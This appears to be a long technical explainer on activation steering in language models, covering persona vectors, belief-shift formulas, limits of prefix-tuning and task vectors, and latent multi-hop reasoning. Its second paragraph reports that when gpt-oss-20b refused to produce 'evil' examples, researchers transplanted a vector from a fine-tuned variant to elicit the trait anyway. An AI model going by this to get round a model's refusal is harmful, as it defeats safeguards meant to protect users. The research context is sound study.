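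Later surveys show that some personas are much easier to select than others. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tested 53 traits in two models, one of which also served as the judge that scored each trait from 0 to 100. Steering raised scores most on traits that the default assistant lacks, such as exaggeration and sycophancy. Nine traits of a capable agent, including resourcefulness and awareness of context, already scored 70 or more without steering, and full-strength steering raised them by an average of only 4 points in one model and 2 in the other. These high starting scores left less room for improvement. The scores also measured whether answers displayed a trait, and an answer can display resourcefulness without solving the problem.

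One of the two models, gpt-oss-20b, refused to write the examples of evil behaviour that the method needs. Zeng and colleagues took the vector from a fine-tuned variant and added it to the original, which then began to show the trait. The vector brought out a mode that the standard procedure's prompts could not, without changing the original's weights.

Vectors can also fail where prompts succeed. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared the two methods on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 out of 100 and prompting 87.9. For public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. The model could imitate these figures when prompted, so the knowledge was in the weights, but the vector did not bring it out. The choice of vector matters too. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) tested constant vectors on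 a set of persona traits in the same model, at strengths that kept the text equally coherent. The plain difference of means scored 49.8, and the best constant vector scored 89.0.

### Steering as a shift in belief

If a model normally infers which mode to use from the text, steering may work like additional evidence or a changed starting assumption. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a formula in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They define a model's belief as the probability it implicitly gives to a concept, such as a particular persona being the one to continue.

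The derivation assumes that the model reads the persona from its state h through a linear score, w·h + c, where w and c are constants. This score is the logarithm of the odds, P/(1 − P), where P is the probability of the persona. Adding αv to the state changes the score by α(w·v), which is the same for every text. In Bayesian reasoning, the log-odds after seeing evidence equal the log-odds beforehand plus a term for the evidence. Since the steering term does not depend on the text, Bigelow and colleagues treat it as a change in the prior, the belief that the model starts with. Worked examples in the prompt count as evidence. With both, the formula in slightly changed notation is

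log(P/(1 − P)) = b₀ + kα + γNʳ.

Here b₀ is the starting belief, k is the effect of one unit of steering strength and N is the number of examples in character. The constants γ and r determine how much the examples count, and r is below 1 because each further example adds less than the one before.

The formula predicts a sharp threshold. Suppose b₀ is −4, k is 4 and the prompt contains no examples. At strengths of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, the probability of the persona is 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. The log-odds rise by the same amount at every step, but most of the change in probability happens between 0.5 and 1.5. An experimenter who tried only weak vectors might conclude that steering had failed.

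Steering and examples should also substitute for each other. If γ is 1 and r is one half, an unsteered model that starts at log-odds of −4 needs 16 examples to reach even odds of adopting the persona. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds reduces this to 4 examples. A prompt that hardly affects the unsteered model can therefore switch a slightly steered one into the persona.

Bigelow and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with five personas, including psychopathic, Machiavellian and narcissistic ones. For each persona, they asked the model whether it would say each of 1,000 statements, yes or no. They varied the number of examples from 0 to 128 and the steering strength over 33 values, then fitted the formula's four constants for each persona. At strengths left out of the fitting, predicted and measured probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98. The correlation was 0.97 for the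 number of examples at which the persona took over. Two other models of similar size and one with 70 billion weights gave similar results.

The formula fits very well, but only over a limited range. It held at strengths between −3 and 3 for three of the personas, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two. With much stronger vectors, the answers approached a coin toss even after many examples. Bas and Novak likewise found that traits grew stronger and then faded as strength increased, whereas the formula predicts that they level off. The gate in the table fails similarly when m exceeds 1. In at least one other model, phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect.

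The fit is also stronger evidence for the arithmetic than for the interpretation as "belief". Any network that chooses between two answers by a linear score would show the same S-shaped curve, whether or not it represents anything like a hypothesis about the text. The measured values were averages over many prompts, and the questions required little calculation.

If the account is right, it has a clear consequence for ability. The probability that a model gives an answer is then a weighted average over its modes:

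P(answer | text) = Σ P(answer | mode, text) × P(mode | text).

Steering changes the weights in this average (the second factor) but not the answers within each mode. If three modes give the right answer to a question with probabilities of 10%, 40% and 60%, no change of weights can raise the overall probability of a right answer above 60%. Bigelow and colleagues add that steering cannot change a model's belief in a concept it does not represent.

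The limit depends on what counts as a mode. For GPT-J and the list of countries, choosing the last item and naming a capital were separate settings, and combining them outperformed the worked examples. A limit calculated only from the tasks that prompts had elicited would therefore have been too low. The formula also assumes that steering does not change the answers within a mode, but it may.

### Can a persona bring abilities with it?

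Some personas include skills. A strong chess player differs from a weak one mainly in making better moves, and a programmer has to write code that runs. If a vector can switch on such a persona, it may seem to supply the skill too.

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, seems to have produced an example. He trained small transformers only to predict the next character in the written records of 16 million chess games. To get a skill vector, he subtracted the mean activation in 2,000 games by weak players from the mean in 2,000 games by strong ones. The larger transformer then played against the chess program Stockfish at its lowest level, from positions reached by 20 random moves. It won 16.7% of these games without the vector and 43.2% with it.

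The vector is a list of 512 numbers that stays the same throughout every game. A good move depends on the board, so the vector cannot contain the moves, and the frozen weights must calculate them. The same network won 69.6% of its unsteered games from the ordinary starting position, which is further evidence that the weights can do this. Adding the vector raised the win rate only to 72.3%. Karvonen suggests that random moves look like weak play, and that a good predictor continues a weak player's game with weak moves. The vector would then correct the network's estimate of who is playing, as the belief account would predict. Subtracting the vector cut the win rate from the ordinary position to 11.9%, so the same direction can also hide skill that the network has.

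Karvonen did not test this explanation directly. One could test it by reaching the same positions through moves that look competent and checking whether the unsteered network then plays as well as the steered one. The comparison between network sizes is consistent with the explanation. A network with half as many layers gained less on the random positions, improving from 15.7% to 31.3%, and Karvonen suggests that the larger network had more latent ability to bring out.

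The reply that the ability "must already be in the weights" can mean two things. One is that the model already uses the ability on some ordinary texts. This is plausible for a vector taken from real games by strong players, and it is clearer in the next section's example, where researchers steered small transformers to one of four tasks they had been trained on. The other is only that the weights can produce the ability from some internal state. This is true by definition whenever a vector succeeds, so it isn't evidence that steering merely selects an ability the model already uses.

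On either reading, a persona's reputation does not determine how skilled it is. A vector for a grandmaster would make the chess network predict a grandmaster's moves as well as its weights allow, but the resulting play may be far below a grandmaster's level. A persona's claims of expertise are even weaker evidence of skill. When Lu and colleagues steered Qwen away from the assistant and told it to be a debugger, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over ten years' experience. It could write that introduction without being any better at finding bugs. A later section looks at how accurate models are when they take on expert personas.

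## Has it been proved that a fixed vector cannot create new computation?

Nobody has proved that a fixed vector cannot create new computation in networks in general, and nobody could, because a small network can be a counterexample. The layer of two neurons in an earlier section output 0 for every input until an added vector made it compute something else. Researchers have proved narrower limits on what a fixed addition can do to one attention layer or on one kind of task. They have also proved that frozen networks, even with random weights, can compute almost any function with well-chosen additions. Most of these results concern methods related to steering, such as trained prompts, and only some of them apply to steering itself.

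### The theorem about prefixes

The best-known limit concerns prefix-tuning, in which the experimenter freezes the model, places one or more trained vectors ahead of the text at every layer, and lets later positions attend to them as if they were tokens. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) derives the effect of these vectors on a single attention head.

Take a prefix of one vector, s. Let aᵢⱼ be the attention weight that position i gave to position j without the prefix, and let pᵢ be the share of its attention that position i now gives to the prefix. The scores between the words of the text have not changed, and all the weights must still add up to 1. Every old weight therefore shrinks by the same factor:

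new aᵢⱼ = (1 − pᵢ) aᵢⱼ.

If a position gave 60% of its attention to one word and 30% to another, and the prefix takes half of the total, the two words are left with 30% and 15%. The first still gets twice as much as the second. No prefix can change that ratio in this layer, whatever its length or content.

The head's output changes in an equally restricted way. If tᵢ was the old output at position i, and W is the matrix that turns vectors into values, the new output is

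(1 − pᵢ) tᵢ + pᵢ Ws.

The prefix pulls the output towards the constant vector Ws. The text affects the strength of this pull, through pᵢ, but not its direction. A prefix of n vectors offers up to n directions, but Petrov and colleagues found that attention was spread over the prefix positions in nearly the same way for every input, so trained prefixes made little use of the extra directions. They also confirmed on the first layer of the language model LLaMA that a prefix left the relative attention within the text unchanged.

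Full fine-tuning has no such restriction, because it can change the matrix H that matches queries to keys. Petrov and colleagues conclude that prefixes can elicit or combine skills a model already has but cannot teach it a task that needs new attention patterns.

Petrov and colleagues tested this on small transformers. The first had one layer and one head, and it learned to sort lists of ten digits into ascending order with 91% accuracy. They then tried to make it sort in descending order. Full fine-tuning reached 85% accuracy, while a prefix of one vector reached 0%. With the prefix, the head still attended to the smallest numbers first, as it had learned to do.

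A second transformer, with one layer and four heads, learned four tasks: sorting numbers in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding 1 to each number and adding 2 to each number. Nothing in the input indicated which task to do, so it did each about a quarter of the time. A prefix trained for one task raised accuracy on that task to between 90% and 98% and lowered accuracy on the other three to 1% or less. Petrov and colleagues think that the attention heads compute the answers to all four tasks in parallel and that the constant shift from the prefix makes the MLP output one of them, much like the gate in the previous section.

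The third transformer had 40 layers and learned the same four tasks. The prefix had ten vectors at each layer, or 400 in all, and was tested on two tasks the model had never seen. On the first, sorting a list and then adding 1 to each number, the prefix raised accuracy from 0% to 93%. The second, the double histogram, replaces each number with the count of its occurrences in the list, so that 3, 5, 3 becomes 2, 1, 2. Accuracy on this task reached only 1% with the prefix, although a transformer needs just two layers and two heads to do it, so the failure was not due to a lack of depth.

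The 93% result matters as much as the 1% result. The model had never sorted and incremented in one go, and a fixed prefix got it to do so by combining two procedures it already had. The 1% result is good evidence of a limit but not a proof, because the theorem covers a single layer and a failed training run shows only that gradient descent did not find a suitable prefix. Petrov and colleagues leave open how far the limits apply to large language models.

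### Why the theorem does not cover steering

A steering vector added at every position can change the ratio of the attention weights on two words, which the theorem rules out for prefixes. It can do this because it multiplies the attention weight on each key by a factor that depends on the key, as derived in an earlier section.

For example, a fixed vector can reverse the order in which a network sorts a list, except for the step that finds the first number. Suppose the list is a shuffled 0 to 7, and an attention head reads a target number t from one entry of the residual stream at the current position. The head gives each number k in the list the score −(k − t)², so it attends most to the number nearest t. If t is the last number written plus 1, then after the network writes 3, the head attends most to 4, and the network counts up. Adding a vector that lowers t by 2 at every position makes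 the head attend most to 2 instead, so the network counts down.

The vector changes the score of each number k by −4k plus an amount that is the same for all keys. This is a shared preference for smaller numbers, which steering can add but a prefix cannot. The trained sorter may contain nothing like the entry t, and Petrov and colleagues did not try to steer it, but the example still shows that their theorem does not also cover steering.

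Another part of their analysis does carry over to steering. A prefix shifts the output of one attention layer, and that shift enters the next. If we leave out the MLP between the layers, the score that the next layer gives a key for a query splits into the same four kinds of term as under steering. Neither a prefix nor a steering vector gives the next layer a new term that depends on the query and key together, whereas full fine-tuning can. The prefix is slightly more flexible here than a steering vector, because the size of its shift varies between positions.

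Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, accept the theorem for shallow transformers but object to using it to explain failures in large models. They found that prefixes in deep language models changed attention patterns considerably and still performed badly, so an inability to change attention was probably not the reason. They attribute the poor performance to the prefix and the text competing for attention that must add up to 1, so lengthening either one leaves less for the other.

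Wang and colleagues then moved the prefix into a separate trained module beside the attention head, where it no longer competed with the text for attention. Across six settings with few training examples, this scored 29.4 percentage points higher on average than ordinary prefix-tuning. Some of the gain may come from a trained matrix in the new module that responds to each query. Still, if they are even partly right, the poor record of prefixes in large models is weaker evidence about steering than it seems, because a steering vector doesn't have to compete with the text for attention.

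### One vector as one worked example

A second limit concerns task vectors, which are internal states computed from worked examples and inserted into a prompt that has none. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) conjecture that a task vector acts like a single worked example blended from the original ones.

In a simplified transformer whose attention has no softmax, this has a precise consequence. The network predicts an answer by multiplying the query x by a matrix M that it builds from the examples in its prompt. From a single example it can build only a rank-one matrix, which has the form uwᵀ, so that

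Mx = u(w·x).

Every answer is a multiple of the same vector u, and the query determines only the multiple.

Such a matrix cannot handle most two-way mappings. Suppose it must turn x into y and y back into x. Both outputs are multiples of u, so y must be a multiple of x, say y = cx. Then Mx = cx, and My = cMx = c²x. Since My must equal x, c is 1 or −1. The only two-way mappings the matrix can handle are therefore copying, where y = x, and negation, where y = −x.

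Dong and colleagues tested the prediction on Llama-7B, comparing a task vector with ten worked examples in the prompt.

| Two-way task | Task vector | Ten worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Switch a letter's case | 55% | 100% |
| Translate between English and French | 35% | 54% |
| Switch between singular and plural | 51% | 76% |
| Give the antonym | 73% | 83% |
| Copy a letter | 98% | 100% |

Task vectors converted letters from lower case to upper case with 91% accuracy, and from upper to lower with 99%, when each direction was tested separately. When the two directions were mixed, the model usually produced the right letter, but its case was close to random. Task vectors came closest to matching the results with worked examples on copying and antonyms. This is what the argument implies if the model represents "happy" and "sad" roughly as opposite vectors.

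This is a limit on what the vector can specify. Llama-7B could switch the case of letters perfectly when it saw ten examples, so its weights supported the task, but the vector failed to elicit it. People who use a vector to look for hidden abilities may therefore miss some that an ordinary prompt would elicit. The result is not evidence about abilities that the weights don't support.

The proof also applies only to the simplified transformer, and the experiment only to vectors taken from examples. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) trains task vectors directly and reports better performance. Using more vectors also helped. In a larger Llama model, Dong and colleagues used prompts with four worked examples and an arrow between each input and its answer. They got 67.2% on two-way tasks without a task vector, 70.4% with one at the last arrow, and 72.5% with a different vector at every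 arrow.

### Random weights and learned biases

The strongest opposing result concerns biases, the constants that set each neuron's threshold. Steering an MLP sublayer amounts to changing these constants. Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024) studied networks with one hidden layer, random frozen weights and adjustable biases in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*. They proved that if the layer is wide enough, then with probability as close to 1 as one likes, some choice of biases makes the network approximate any given continuous function on a bounded region, to any accuracy.

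The proof starts from an older theorem that some ordinary trained network approximates the function. A large enough random layer will, by chance, contain a near-copy of each hidden neuron in that network. The experimenter sets the biases of the near-copies to the right values and makes all the other biases so low that the other neurons never activate. The neurons that can still activate form a close copy of the trained network.

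This requires an enormous layer. Suppose a needed neuron has ten weights, and each random weight has a 1% chance of being close enough. Then only about one random neuron in 10²⁰ has all ten weights close enough, and a useful network needs many such neurons. Williams and colleagues describe the widths in their proof as "exceedingly massive" and treat it as a proof that suitable biases exist, not as an estimate of how many neurons are needed in practice.

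Their experiments needed far fewer neurons. They took one network with 32,000 hidden neurons, kept its random weights fixed, and trained a separate set of biases for each of seven image-recognition tasks, such as identifying handwritten digits or items of clothing. On most tasks the network did about as well as one of the same size with all of its roughly 25 million parameters trained, and it was significantly worse on only one. Williams and colleagues also proved a version for recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every step, so the result also covers calculations that take more than one pass.

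These networks had learned nothing before their biases were trained, so the claim that a fixed addition can only bring out what training put into the weights is false as a general statement about networks. In a sense, the biases still only select, since every useful neuron was already in the frozen layer, but selecting a few neurons from an astronomical number of random ones is a way of building a network. Whether selection is a real limit depends on how finely the experimenter can select.

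### Prompts that contain the answer

Several theorems show that a frozen transformer can compute almost anything with the right prompt. Most of them concern soft prompts, which are trained vectors placed before the text at the model's input. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) proved in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* that a single attention head with a suitable prefix can approximate any continuous function on a sphere. This sounds like the opposite of the limiting theorem they had published a few months earlier.

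The two results are compatible. In the later one, the text consists of a single vector x, so there is no attention between text positions to rearrange. The prefix acts as a lookup table in which each vector stores a point on the sphere and the function's value there. The head attends most to the stored points near x and combines their values.

The table may have to be very long. For a sphere of dimension m, the length that their proof guarantees to be enough grows as the permitted error ε shrinks, at the rate

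ε^−(10 + 14m + 4m²).

The proof requires m to be at least 8, and for m = 8 the exponent is −378. Halving the permitted error then multiplies the prefix length proved sufficient by about 10¹¹⁴. Shorter prefixes may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't prove this. Petrov and colleagues also chose the head's "pretrained" weights to make the proof work, and training might never produce such weights.

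Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, removed the need for specially chosen weights. They proved that a transformer with one attention layer and random weights almost surely has a soft prompt that makes it approximate any function in a broad class of continuous ones. The prompt does not depend on the query. It makes the network calculate

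Σ yᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2h²) / Σ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2h²),

which is an average of known values yᵢ, with more weight on those whose points xᵢ lie near the query x. The constant h sets how quickly the weight falls off with distance. A prompt of n vectors holds n known points, so greater accuracy requires a longer prompt.

In these proofs, the frozen network provides a general lookup procedure, and the prompt specifies the function. *Ask, and it shall be given* goes furthest, proving that one finite transformer can compute any computable function given the right prompt. The transformer works like a computer, with the prompt as its program.

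Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, put the function into the weights instead. They rounded inputs and outputs to a grid, which leaves a finite number of possible functions, and constructed a transformer that contains all of them. The prompt only supplies the number of the function to use. They also proved that for any single-layer transformer whose weights meet certain assumptions, there are simple datasets that no prompt, however long, can make it reproduce. What a prompt can achieve therefore depends heavily on the network.

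A steering vector is a poor substitute for the tables in these proofs because its size is fixed, while the tables grow with the accuracy required. *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers* proves that for a transformer with one layer and one head, the number of soft-prompt vectors needed to memorise any dataset grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. These table-based constructions show that no general theorem can rule out new computation, but they don't provide a method for steering.

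Limits on ordinary text prompts do not automatically apply to steering vectors either. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that text prompts of reasonable length cannot make any one transformer solve every possible task on certain sets of questions. They also prove that finding the best prompt is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method is known and probably none exists. But Mishra and colleagues showed that steered states almost surely differ from every state that text can produce.

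### Predictors that can only update

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) derives limits on prompting from what a network learned to predict, regardless of its architecture. A network trained on many tasks learns to act like a Bayesian predictor, and a prompt acts as evidence about which task it has been given. A prompt can adapt the network to one of its training tasks, but generally not to a substantially new task or an arbitrary mixture of training tasks.

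Their experiments used sequences of coin flips. In training, every sequence came from a coin with a different bias, and all biases were equally common. After seeing h heads in n flips, the ideal predictor gives the next head a probability of

(h + 1)/(n + 2).

Now suppose there are only two coins, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 80%, and each sequence comes from one of them. After one head, the ideal predictor for these coins gives the next flip a 68% chance of heads. After ten heads in a row it gives 80%, and it never goes higher because neither coin lands heads more often than that. The trained predictor gives 67% after one head but 92% after ten.

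A text prompt can only add imaginary flips. Two extra heads and two extra tails bring the prediction after ten heads down to 81%, which is nearly right, but the prediction after one head falls to 57%, which is too low. More imaginary flips slow the predictor's learning, and fewer let it overshoot. No number of them gives the right answer in both cases, so the new situation requires a different rule for updating.

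Soft prompts can put the network into states that no sequence of flips produces. Six trained vectors did better than the best sequence of six flips at adapting a transformer to a coin with a 20% chance of heads. Soft prompts even made untrained networks predict well, which the Bayesian account doesn't explain. But they did not reach optimal predictions on the mixture of two coins either, while methods that changed the weights could. Genewein and colleagues call the limits of soft prompts unclear, and add that it is hard to say what counts as substantially new for the largest models, because their training data cover so much.

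This is close to the account of steering as a shift in belief. If steering only changes the odds that a model gives to its learned modes, the same limit applies. But the untrained networks show that vectors can also have effects unrelated to belief.

### Wiring and address

A network of one or two neurons is enough to reconcile these results. Let a and b each be 0 or 1, and let step(z) be 1 when z is positive and 0 otherwise. A single neuron calculates

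step(a + b − θ).

With a threshold θ of 0.5 it computes OR, and with 1.5 it computes AND. As an earlier section explained, no threshold gives XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. Petrov and colleagues found the same kind of limit in their sorter, where the fixed part of the network lacked something the task required.

Now take two neurons and subtract the second from the first:

step(a + b − 0.5) − step(a + b − c − 0.5).

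Here c is another entry of the residual stream. If c was 0 in everything the network has processed, the two neurons have always had the same value and the output has always been 0, but a steering vector can change c.

| Inputs | Output at c = 0 | Output at c = 1 | Output at c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly one is 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At c = 1 the second neuron computes AND, so the network computes OR minus AND, which is XOR. At c = 2 the second neuron is never active, so the network computes OR. Adding one number has produced two functions that the network had never computed, and studying its past behaviour would have revealed no sign of either.

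Either of two small changes stops the vector from producing XOR. If the first neuron also reads c, both thresholds move together, so the neurons still agree and the output is 0 for every value of c. The network still contains two neurons that could make XOR, but the vector cannot set them differently. If instead the network adds the two neurons' outputs rather than subtracting them, then at c = 1 it calculates OR plus AND, which is a + b. The vector can still set the second neuron's threshold separately, but the network lacks the connection that subtracts that neuron's output, which XOR needs.

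A vector can therefore reveal a function that nobody has seen before only if the frozen weights already contain a circuit for it and the vector can set the relevant parts of that circuit without disturbing the rest. In the theorem of Williams and colleagues, the huge random layer guarantees the first condition, and a separate bias for every neuron guarantees the second. The soft-prompt theorems meet both conditions with a general lookup procedure and a table as long as necessary, but a trained language model is not guaranteed to meet either.

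Training does not favor wiring that never affects the output. Wiring that could be useful in a way the model has never used it must come from procedures the model learned for other purposes, as with sorting and adding 1, or from chance. Two neurons could plausibly be connected in a useful way by chance, but a long calculation needs many particular neurons and connections at once, and each additional one makes it less likely that they all exist by chance.

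### How many numbers the experimenter can set

Address depends partly on how many numbers the experimenter can choose. The counts below are for GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers, 1,600 entries in its residual stream and 6,400 neurons in each MLP sublayer.

| What the experimenter sets | Free numbers |
|---|---|
| One steering vector at one layer | 1,600 |
| A separate steering vector at each layer | 76,800 |
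| One bias for every MLP neuron | 307,200 |
| All the weights | about 1.5 billion |

For a given input, the 6,400 neurons of one MLP sublayer have 2⁶⁴⁰⁰ possible on/off patterns. A standard result in geometry, on how many regions 6,400 flat boundaries can create in a 1,600-dimensional space, implies that all possible steering vectors together can produce fewer than 2⁵²⁰⁰ of these patterns, which is less than one in 2¹²⁰⁰. A steering vector generally cannot reproduce the method of Williams and colleagues, which switches off every neuron except a chosen few.

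However, the vector's 1,600 entries, at 16 bits each, hold 3,200 bytes, about as much as a page of plain text. That is enough for a short program, if the network could run one encoded this way. Language models learn to follow procedures written in a prompt, but ordinary training doesn't teach them to follow one encoded in an added vector.

*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) analyses transformers that learn a set of K tasks. The directions that distinguish these tasks span at most K − 1 dimensions. When predictions for unfamiliar tasks vary in many more independent ways, a smooth readout cannot produce them all from states near that small space, and the network's states leave it almost at a right angle. A steering vector made by averaging or combining vectors for known tasks would stay inside the space, however many components it has, but trained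 vectors, such as the kind researchers have trained on mathematics, can leave it.

Free numbers are also not equally useful. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a form of fine-tuning that adds a small trained correction to a weight matrix. In its smallest version the correction is baᵀ, where a and b are trained vectors, and its effect on an input x is

b(a·x).

*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) points out that this is a steering vector b whose strength depends on the input. For a 1,600 by 6,400 matrix, specifying it takes 8,000 numbers.

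Petrov and colleagues used the double histogram task to compare this kind of correction with a prefix. They trained a four-layer transformer on the original four tasks, then applied the smallest LoRA correction to its MLP sublayers only, leaving the attention weights frozen. The corrected model reached 92% on the new task, while a prefix with the same number of trained parameters reached 0%. The prefix had as much room to store information, but its trained vectors could interact with the text only through the attention they received. That attention can vary with the input, whereas a fixed steering vector always has the same strength, so any dependence on the input has to come from the frozen weights.

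## Why is multi-step inference hard to supply with a fixed vector?

Each step of a multi-step inference depends on the input, but a steering vector is the same for every input. To name the capital of the country where Pelé was born, a model has to identify Brazil first and then look up its capital. Researchers call this a two-hop question and call Brazil the bridge. If the model must answer without writing out intermediate steps, it has to do both lookups in a single forward pass, which is one run through its layers.

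For this to work, some layer must find the country, which differs from person to person. It must write the country into the residual stream where a later layer can read it, and enough layers must remain to look up the capital.

### The missing middle term

Suppose a model fails because its residual stream does not represent the country at the layer that needs it, and an experimenter tries to repair this with a steering vector v. Let h(x) be the state for person x, R the matrix with which a later layer reads the country, and c(x) the reading that stands for the right country. The steered model needs

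R(h(x) + v) = c(x)

for every person x. Writing this out for Pelé and for Frida Kahlo and subtracting one equation from the other gives

R(h(Pelé) − h(Kahlo)) = c(Pelé) − c(Kahlo).

The vector cancels out of the difference between the two states. Before any steering, the states must already differ by exactly the difference between Brazil and Mexico, so the model must already have done the first lookup. A vector that stands for Brazil would make the model answer "Brasília" for everyone, which is right only for Brazilians. A later layer that reads the state nonlinearly might derive the country from the name, but then the frozen weights do the lookup and the vector at most starts it.

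A fixed vector can still help in some ways. It might trigger a lookup that the weights encode but the model does not otherwise run, or make the last position attend more to names. In both cases, the model supplies the part that varies between questions.

### Running out of layers

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) searched for the two steps inside six models with 6.9 to 70 billion weights. A typical prompt was "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To find out what a state represented, they copied it into a separate prompt that led the model to describe the entity it encoded. In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the bridge (here, John Lennon) first appeared around layer 8 on average, at the word "Imagine". The answer (Yoko Ono) first appeared around layer 17, at the last word. The method gives only a partial view, because it detected the bridge at the first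 of these positions in 41–78% of cases.

Biran and colleagues then took questions that a model got wrong although it answered each half correctly on its own. They used a method they call back-patching, in which they recorded the state at one layer, ran the question again and inserted that state at an earlier layer. For 32–66% of the questions, depending on the model and the position, some choice of the two layers produced the right answer. They suggest that a model can "run out" of layers, because by the time it has found the bridge, it may have passed the layers that store the second fact. The percentages are higher than any single pair of layers would give, because a question counted as repaired if any pair worked, and the successful pair differed between questions.

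With back-patching, the weights do produce the right answer from some internal state, so these models do not lack the inference in the strictest sense of "lacking a computation". But the state they need represents John Lennon for one question and someone else for the next. Even if a suitable state exists for every question, there may not be one vector that leads to all of them.

However, *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether the layers resolve the hops in sequence. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models retrieved the right bridge but their higher layers often did not use it. A fixed vector is more likely to help with that kind of failure, because the bridge, which varies by prompt, is already present and only needs more influence.

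### How many steps models manage without writing

Small models do badly at multi-step inference even when the prompt contains all the facts. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models from scratch with up to 8 billion weights. The test gave three people's birth years and three statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", then asked for Bob's birth year. No model reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing among the three years. The 8-billion-weight transformers came closest, at about 50%, but lost most of their advantage over guessing when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text.

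A model can also know both facts and still fail to combine them. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models could combine an invented fact with a real one, but not two invented facts. The type of bridge also matters. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues left out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. The best models combined the facts in 80% of cases when the bridge was a country, but in only 5% when it was a year. The question about Pelé is therefore one of the easier kinds.

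Newer models are much better at multi-step inference. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tests this with questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

With four hops, every model was at or near chance. The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini came from prompts that ended with the numbers from 1 to 300. Without this filler, Gemini scored 46% and 18%. The filler contains no information about the question and adds no layers, but gives the model more positions at which to compute in parallel. So these models had some ability that an ordinary prompt did not bring out, and a steering vector might conceivably bring out some of it too.

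Another of Greenblatt's comparisons shows how much accuracy falls when a question adds a step that depends on an earlier result. Gemini 3 Pro was right 89.0% of the time when it had to recall two numbers and add them, but only 36.0% of the time when it also had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum. Claude Opus 4.5 dropped from 85.7% to 7.3%. The model can recall the two numbers in parallel, but it cannot look up the element until it has the sum.

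Subramani's *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* reported a further advance in September 2026. One set of prompts asked for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. A city's airport was named after the inventor, and the prompts identified the city in increasingly indirect ways.

| How the prompt identified the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
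|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani ran each prompt 20 or 50 times per model, and OpenAI's interface reported no hidden reasoning. Astra reportedly runs some of its layers more than once for each token, a design called a looped transformer, which Raschka explains in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers*. Subramani suspects that looping gives the model more chances to retrieve facts stored in its early layers, as back-patching did by hand. According to Subramani, OpenAI instead attributes the result to the model's greater intelligence.

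*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026) applies a broader set of tests from Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Astra scored 100% on chains of up to ten lookups, compared with 63% for GPT-5.5. It still solved only 31% of the sudoku puzzles and 15% of the puzzles in KenKen, a similar number puzzle.

Some transformers can therefore now chain facts without writing out the intermediate steps. But the models that chain more facts have different weights, and Astra may also make extra passes through its layers. A steering vector changes neither the weights nor the number of passes.

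### An edit that suits each input

An added vector can supply a middle term if the experimenter chooses the vector to match the input. Shih and colleagues did this in the state-tracking experiment described earlier. Each task state consisted of the hidden bit and one of four visible positions, and the position did not depend on the order of the moves.

To find where the model represented the bit, they averaged the residual stream at layer 12 for each state. The differences between the averages for the two values of the bit gave them a space of at most 16 dimensions. They then changed the model's state to

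h′ = h + P(μ(s′) − μ(s)),

where μ(s) is the average activation for the current state s, s′ is the same state with the hidden bit reversed, and P keeps only the part of the difference that lies in the chosen space. This is the edit that the model followed on 80% and 91% of items in the two versions of the task.

To check whether the edit merely inserted an answer, they inserted a real occurrence of the reversed state from another text, where it had led to a different result. The model followed the current move on 80% and 90% of items and the old result on the rest. When the model wrote its own sequence of states in the second version of the task, it stayed on the altered path on about 86% of items at each of the next three states. The effect was weaker in the first version. The single-step result held in a second model family, Mistral, at 93% and 94%.

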